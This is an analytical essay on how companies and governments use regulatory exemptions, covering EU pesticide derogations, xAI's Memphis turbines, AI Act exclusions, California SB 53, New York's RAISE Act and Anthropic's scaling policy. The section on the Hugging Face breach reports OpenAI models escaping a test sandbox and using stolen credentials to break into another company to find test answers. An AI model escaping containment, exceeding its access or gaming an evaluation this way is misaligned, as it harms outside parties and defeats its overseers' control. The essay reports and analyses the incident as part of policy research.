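Critics and the industry disagree about why member states keep granting the exemptions. PAN Europe, in its *EU Court of Justice ruling C-162/21 on emergency authorisations not implemented*, accuses a majority of member states of abusing derogations for more than a decade. Krishak Jagat's *CropLife Europe’s comment on the ECJ preliminary ruling on art 53* (2023) reports that CropLife Europe, which represents pesticide makers, also opposes using derogations regularly but blames slow approval of alternative products. The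 group argues that farmers with no other option need some way to protect their crops.

The number of renewals isn't enough to tell who is right. The EU had already banned these seeds because of the risk to bees, so an emergency permission was unlikely to be a step towards ordinary approval. It could only be a temporary measure until farmers had another way to protect the crop. CropLife's explanation would be more convincing if the permitted area shrank each year as alternatives arrived, whereas a permission renewed unchanged would look more like a substitute for the approval that the EU had withdrawn.

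Treated seeds are also hard to justify as an emergency measure, because farmers sow them before anyone knows how bad that year's pests will be. The national authorities that grant derogations have their own farmers' interests to consider, much as state bank examiners were more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has relied on a temporary exemption from air pollution rules to power a data centre. The data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, and gets electricity from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A major new source of air pollution normally needs a permit before construction starts, and has to install the best available pollution controls. Waiting for a permit could have delayed the electricity and therefore the computing power that xAI needed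 for its models.

According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the company's gas turbines would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI takes the same position and argues that it relied on the regulator's view. It began with 18 turbines that summer and has since expanded to 57, according to court filings described in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Any of the original 18 that stayed in place would have passed the 12-month limit by the end of summer 2026.

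The civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) sued in April, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without a permit. Stan reports the NAACP's estimate that the turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute heavily to smog. The plaintiffs also stress that the turbines would be hard to move. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries.

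In January 2026, while the dispute was under way, the EPA (2026) published new emission standards for stationary turbines, with a separate category for temporary ones. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), a turbine that stays in place for more than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period. An owner who leaves a turbine in place for 25 months could therefore face penalties for all 25, not just the last one.

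Some companies wanted the EPA to go further and treat temporary turbines as "nonroad engines", a category for movable machinery such as construction equipment. According to the law firm Clark Hill, a turbine that the EPA recognised as a mobile source would no longer need a construction permit. The EPA included a nonroad exclusion in its rule, but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* points out that nobody can use it until the agency adopts emission standards and a certification procedure for portable turbines. In mid-2026, the EPA (2026) corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule.

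In June, the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the NAACP's case against xAI, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. Mississippi's governor also appealed to "vital state and national interests". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok, the company's AI model, for targeting. The dispute had thus expanded from temporary equipment to national security, and the national security argument would have protected xAI even if the turbines didn't qualify as mobile or temporary.

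The court refused the Justice Department's request on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's air quality plan adopts. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that this did not bind the court. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

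Parts of this case look like exemption shopping, because xAI relied on two exemptions at once and putting a turbine on a trailer changes its legal category much more than its emissions. But trailer-mounted turbines are quick to install, so a company in a hurry might choose them even if it could get a permit in a day. If xAI used the same equipment at sites where it already had a permit, speed would be a more likely motive than avoiding a permit.

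The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, which a company racing to build large data centres might well accept in return for an early start. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $1.2 billion. The regulator's assurance probably made either penalty seem unlikely in July 2025. The assurance saved xAI the wait for a permit, but it gave the company much less protection against the NAACP's lawsuit than a permit would have.

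## Exceptions in public AI rules

The air pollution law in the xAI case is decades old, and judges have often applied its exceptions. Laws written specifically for AI are so new that several of their exceptions have never been used, because the duties they would lift don't apply yet.

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used in certain sensitive areas listed in an annex, such as hiring, education or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The duties for these systems include risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight, and most were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities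 were running late. The delay applied automatically to every company, including any that were ready to comply.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act's scope exclusions already matter because some parts of the Act are in force, including its bans on certain practices and its duties for developers of general-purpose models. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus left the main exclusions unchanged.

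The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The word "exclusively" narrows this considerably. A company that sells the same face recognition software to an army and to a chain of shops can rely on the exclusion for the army's copy but not for the shops'. Companies don't have to notify anyone when they do so, so nobody knows how many systems the exclusion covers.

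Besides exempting purely scientific systems, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A commercial developer can use this exclusion for every product it makes. The exclusion ends at launch, so it doesn't cover products on sale, but it leaves a gap in the rules for harm that a system causes during testing.

The Act's open-source exclusion doesn't cover systems that are high-risk, use a banned practice or have to meet the transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A developer therefore can't escape the high-risk duties by releasing a hiring tool under a free and open-source licence.

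A developer can qualify for another exception just by adding a sentence to its product's terms. A business that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal role of provider, and the original developer has to help it comply by sharing documents and giving technical access. The original developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one. A developer that wants hospitals and banks as customers may still leave that sentence out, because it would rule out the uses they had in mind.

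### Deciding that a system isn't high-risk

A provider can also decide that its own system is not high-risk even though it works in a listed area. Under Article 6(3), the system must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate job applications.
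- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example would be software that shows a school which teachers mark more harshly than their colleagues.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

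These exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or health. A system that does so in a listed area is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if the company describes the ranking as preparatory. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether software that only summarises each CV for a recruiter evaluates the applicant, because it doesn't score anybody, but what it leaves out could affect who gets an interview.

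The provider has to document its assessment before launch, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration. The European Union kept it in the final law as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removed the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of the grounds for the classification from the form. A journalist who looks up a system will still see which of the four conditions the company relied on, but not why the company thought it applied.

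Even in this form, the database should let outsiders count the companies using a self-classification path, which they can rarely do. If dozens of similar hiring products appeared under "narrow procedural task", researchers could test a few of them. But a provider can avoid registration by arguing that its system isn't in a listed area at all. A company that dislikes the publicity of Article 6(3) can make that argument instead, and the count won't include it.

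Article 80 of the Act provides for fines when a provider misclassifies a system to circumvent the high-risk requirements. Few other rules come as close to penalising exemption shopping itself. However, an authority would need evidence of the provider's motive, and the main document on file would be the provider's own assessment.

The Omnibus also cut the maximum fine for many mid-sized companies. Breaches of most high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit was already the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", which are larger but employ fewer than 750 people. For a company with 500 employees and €100 million in turnover, the maximum drops from €15 million to €3 million. If the chance of detection stays the same, the expected penalty for a false classification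 could fall by up to four fifths.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The Commission's 2026 draft is a step towards that list. Such examples make it safer for a company to claim an exemption if its product clearly matches a low-risk example, and harder to defend the claim if the product matches a high-risk one. They may also show other companies how to word their product descriptions to qualify.

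Wording matters for regulated products too. The Omnibus redefined a safety component partly by its intended purpose, which the provider determines, according to the regulation's preamble. AI that a product uses only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one. A lift maker could therefore describe software that controls how the lift slows down at each floor as a way to give passengers a smoother ride. The European Union anticipated this and added that AI counts as a safety component, whatever its stated purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The lift maker would then have to argue about what happens when the software fails, which engineers can check more easily than its purpose.

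The Omnibus moved industrial machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of its provisions apply directly, and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also lift particular high-risk duties for other products if existing product law protects people at least as well. How far these changes exempt manufacturers will depend on what the Commission writes. If the replacement requirements are equally strict, manufacturers will only avoid having to comply with two laws.

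### Urgent use and systems already on sale

Article 46, the Act's emergency route, lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before the provider has finished the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and the permission lasts only while the assessment continues. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, whereas the FDA's emergency authorisations lower the standard. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

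In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection agencies can start using an AI system first and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

Companies may not use Article 46 much. For most of the listed areas, the Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment, so they don't have to wait for an outside inspector anyway. The exemption would save more time for biometric systems and regulated products, which can need an independent body's approval.

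The relief for systems already on sale looks more attractive. The high-risk duties won't apply to a system that reached the market before they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarified and widened this relief. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model with no extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

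A company that expects to finish a hiring tool in early 2028 therefore has a strong reason to sell one copy by 1 December 2027. If full compliance costs $70 million, as in the earlier invented figures, the company could spend a great deal on finishing early and still save money. The condition about design may also lead a company that wants to keep the relief to put off a major improvement, even one that would make the system safer. Because software changes so often, the relief may not last long for many products, depending largely on which updates the authorities regard as significant.

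| Path in the AI Act | What the company has to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military and national security exclusion | Keep the system exclusively to those purposes | Available; leaves no public record |
| Exclusion for research and testing before launch | Stay off the market and avoid real-world tests | Available; leaves no public record |
| Open-source exclusion | Use a free and open-source licence, for a system outside the stricter categories | Available |
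| Article 6(3) self-classification | Document the assessment and register the system | On paper until the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Article 46 derogation | Make a justified request to a national authority | On paper until the high-risk duties start |
| Relief for existing high-risk systems | Sell one unit before the deadline and keep the design | Companies can prepare for it now |
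| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | Have the system on the market before 2 August 2026 | Expired on 2 December 2026 |

The last path in the table is the only one of these temporary reliefs that has expired. It gave providers of existing generative systems four more months to start marking their output as artificial. Its start and end dates were fixed, so a company couldn't renew it, although legislators could have extended it.

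### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so some of its exceptions already have practical effects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The law uses two numerical thresholds to exclude companies. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish a shorter report when they release a model. An official analysis for the California Assembly lists this shorter report among the late changes to the bill.

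The drafters closed some obvious gaps. The threshold of 10^26 operations counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run, so the developer Pistillo and Villalobos imagine could not stay below it by fine-tuning an existing model. A company also cannot reduce its revenue on paper by moving sales to a subsidiary, because its affiliates' revenue is included.

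Under the revenue test, a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training but sells almost nothing isn't a large frontier developer, however capable its models are. The test also delays the framework duty for fast-growing companies. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 takes on the duty in 2028. Either the laboratory or the company could benefit without planning to, since young companies often spend heavily before they earn much.

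A large developer can change its framework without anyone's approval. Because it has 30 days to publish a material change, the new policy can take effect before the public sees it. The developer must then follow the new version. The state can punish a company for breaking its promises but has much less power over a company that makes weaker ones. Some companies have also written separate documents for legal compliance. The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was about what the company's own framework had required.

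Two further provisions give developers some discretion. SB 53 doesn't treat a model as deployed if the company shares it with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a large trial with selected partners might not trigger the release report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

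SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of the state's. California's Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict, and the developer must declare that it will follow them. The substitution covers only incident reporting, and breaking the designated federal standard would still violate SB 53, which limits what a company could gain by switching. There is no general federal law on reporting frontier AI incidents, so the option has had no practical effect.

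In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the general approach of the three state laws. He sees mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That defence is strongest if the laws make companies reveal the events that would show whether stricter rules are necessary. SB 53 apparently did not do this in July 2026.

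### The Hugging Face breach as a reporting case

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, broke out, and reasoned that the answers to their test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems with the help of stolen credentials, in an attack that involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

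Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after the attack had been stopped.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

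- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
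- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and no one has reported damage near $1 billion, so the first three parts don't apply. KQED reported that the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report.

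The fourth part leaves some room for argument. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the models would escape and attack another company. If "this behaviour" means deceiving the developer to evade its controls, the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI rather than exploited a software flaw, and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would probably see enough doubt to justify not reporting the episode.

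Developers therefore classify their own incidents, deciding whether an event meets the definition for reporting. The state is unlikely to question that decision if it doesn't know about the event. Even if a developer reports an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the public would not automatically be informed.

The gap came from late amendments that, according to the California Assembly analysis, narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. There is a reasonable case for this, because developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a regulator that received every instance would struggle to find the serious ones. But the Hugging Face breach harmed an outside company, which an ordinary failed test does not. A definition that included unauthorised access to a third party's computers would have covered the breach without requiring a report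 on every test.

OpenAI disclosed the incident, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This is only weak evidence that developers will volunteer such information, since the victim had already made the attack public. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may have kept quiet about incidents that the law didn't require them to report. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

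Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August OpenAI asked California to expand its law to require stronger cybersecurity, as well as monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

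By then OpenAI had a commercial reason to want such rules, because it had already paid for similar safeguards. It said its new security measures had needed "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals and that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI also had reason to look responsible after the breach. Its motives matter less than whether the extra duty would work. A duty to monitor would at least make a developer less likely to first hear about an escape from the victim.

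### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law follows California's much more closely.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
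|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

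The original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation, which would have included a laboratory with large training runs and no sales. The amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue, which leaves out such a laboratory, as California's revenue test does.

New York's 72-hour deadline and higher repeat penalties make its law the more burdensome of the two for a company that has to report. Neither applies to an event that falls outside the definition of an incident. Because the two laws have matching thresholds, a company gains little by choosing one state over the other, and a developer whose revenue exempts it from one law will usually be exempt from both. The RAISE Act and its exceptions don't take effect until January.

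### When training gets cheaper

Both states use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models, but fewer of those models reach it as training becomes more efficient. In December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models used less than this amount, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. He attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

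Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year, 1.1 × 10^26 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^25 the year after that. In the third year, a model with the same abilities would fall below the threshold in California and New York. The scope exclusion would therefore cover more capable models as training became more efficient, even if no company redesigned a model to avoid the law.

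Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so it must still publish a framework if it has enough revenue. In a reply to backslashN, LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. A new company whose best model took 8 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or report incidents, even if its model matched one that had brought an older rival under the law.

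The same model would probably still face the heavier duties under the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, but a lower threshold also catches more harmless models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that used 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection and that of critics of a high threshold both arise because the number is fixed. It covers more companies as computing power gets cheaper and companies use more of it, but misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient.

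backslashN drew a broader conclusion, that cheap training undermines proposed international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that the newest methods cut the requirement by a factor of about three, which would still leave a model like Anthropic's Fable 5.0 at around 10^26 operations. These are an outsider's estimates, and they suggest that the threshold could still catch the most capable models for now, but with little margin.

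Changing how a rule measures training can shift development toward methods the new measure misses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic figures that show how much such a limit could miss. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which brings its own safety risks. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data and the capability scores come from different test settings.

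Companies have less room to avoid SB 53 by shifting computation to reinforcement learning, because the law counts that computation too. Better algorithms could still let them build equally capable models with less computation and stay below the law's threshold. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on those recommendations, so updates are slower than the technical progress they are supposed to follow.

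Anthropic proposes limits that combine several kinds of evidence, including a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the role of AI in developing new systems. These measures indicate danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they give the developer more influence over the result, since a capability score depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic's proposal would reduce that problem, but not remove it, by giving independent evaluators access to the companies' internal processes.

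### Federal agencies' own AI

US federal agencies can choose between exceptions whenever they use AI for important decisions. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21 calls an AI use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses need safeguards such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these in place and must stop using systems that don't comply.

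The memo lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, including some uses in medical care, law enforcement and public benefits. An agency can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. If the agency accepts that a use is high-impact, its chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards after finding in writing that they would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track each waiver, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. The memo also exempts some small, time-limited pilot programmes.

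Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for a fraud check. It can argue that the flag isn't a principal basis for any decision, because an employee reviews every flagged claim. That argument removes all the safeguards, while a waiver removes only the ones it names and comes with a public explanation. The cost formula predicts that agencies will prefer the argument to a waiver, even for some uses that a waiver would describe more honestly.

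The waiver is also a weaker check than most, because the official who decides on it works for the agency that wants it. Refusing may delay a colleague's project, but an official who agrees has to sign a finding that the budget office will see. The publication requirement probably discourages careless waivers more than the approval requirement does.

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so these paths leave more evidence than most of those in the AI Act. Many government uses of AI are routine office work, so the informative cases are those the memo presumes to be high-impact but the agency reclassified. A researcher could compare them with similar uses at agencies that accepted the high-impact label. If two agencies ran nearly the same fraud software and only one called it high-impact, at least one of them would need to justify its classification.

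### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, which gives it the longest record of any AI rule discussed here. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

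The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, carry more weight than any other factor, or override conclusions that people reached in other ways. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this definition. If a recruiter reads each application and a score, the employer can conclude that the score carries no more weight than the recruiter's opinion, and it doesn't have to register that conclusion anywhere.

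For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, meaning fewer than 5% of the employers had published one, and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might use no automated tool, use one outside the law's definition, or be ignoring its obligations. They called this state "null compliance".

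Employers had good reasons to stay silent. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, reach $1,500 for later ones, and can build up daily. But an audit that shows a large gap between groups could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination under other laws, which would cost the employer much more. The employers with the worst results therefore had the most to gain by deciding that the law didn't apply to them. The study can't show how many reasoned this way, and the law was still new in 2024.

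Later evidence makes it less plausible that all the silence was innocent. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in two years. Candidates rarely know that software has scored them, particularly if the employer has decided it doesn't need to tell them.

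## Exception clauses in frontier lab policies

Frontier AI developers wrote both the requirements and the exceptions in their safety frameworks, whereas employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software but didn't write the law. How easily a company can use an exception often depends on small choices of wording, such as whether its executives need strong evidence about a rival before relaxing a safeguard or before tightening one.

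### Who approves what at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, only after both officers have approved it.

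If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and bases its decision even partly on marginal risk, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. A marginal-risk argument can therefore require the extra analysis without requiring the extra approval. The policy doesn't define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

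The easiest finding to make is that a model's risk is acceptable without comparing it to rivals' models, which needs the approval of two people who work together. Arguing that the risk is high but rivals' models are just as dangerous takes more work and gives two other bodies a chance to refuse. An executive who wanted to avoid that would have a reason to describe the risk as low. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, but the same two people decide whether a report meets that commitment.

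Some checks come afterwards. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The most useful check is probably the Trust's power, since April 2026, to request an outside review of any risk report, though the policy allows that review to be private.

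The policy also lets Anthropic depart from safeguards it has described in a report. Anthropic must either follow the description or record noteworthy changes, usually in a later report, so the public might not learn about a weakened safeguard until several months after the change. Anthropic says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it doesn't require anyone's approval for them.

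Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, called its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve it. This commitment addresses something close to exemption shopping. It is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce because it depends on the company's motive, and a company that misses a goal has usually also learned something that could justify changing it.

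### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review whenever the Trust requests one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each make this finding, so the executives can't block it. The redaction condition also gives the company a good incentive to publish more information, since that is one way to avoid a compulsory review.

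The first condition is harder for outsiders to establish. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Models can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. If effective scale (the combined gain from more computation and better algorithms) normally grew ninefold a year, double the rate would be 81-fold a year. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

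Version 3.4 narrowed this definition. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while other factors halved it, overall progress would continue at its old rate, and Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even though half of the progress depended on AI. Its reason is that AI might only keep offsetting the slowdown, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This reason is coherent, but the change took effect only a week before July 15, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its next risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

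Anthropic's position changed in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but unless the Trust requests a review, the rule depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold and still argue that no report needed a review yet.

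An unfavourable review can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't stop a release, and the policy doesn't require the company to act on it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, so the decision may come before their comments. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier and may later require this.

Outside reviewers can identify claims that a company hasn't adequately supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the reviews Anthropic has already arranged, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in the February 2026 report that the risk was very low. The claim may still be true, but a finding of very low risk is the kind that needs the fewest approvals.

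Control over publication can weaken this check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and they expected different terms for later reviews. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, arguing that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't examine that evidence.

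### When Anthropic would delay development

An appendix to the policy contains what Anthropic calls commitments related to competitors. These require more of the company when it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful, whereas most competitor clauses allow a company to weaken its safeguards when rivals are careless. The last row of the table is inferred from the cases that the other three rows don't cover.

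| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay development or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
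| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one can't make a strong safety argument | Nothing specific | Only if Anthropic chooses to |

The last situation seems the most likely in a close race. If Anthropic had five such competitors and only four were careful, the fifth would be enough to release Anthropic from its second promise. Anthropic would still have its ordinary safeguards and could decide to wait, but the policy would not require a delay.

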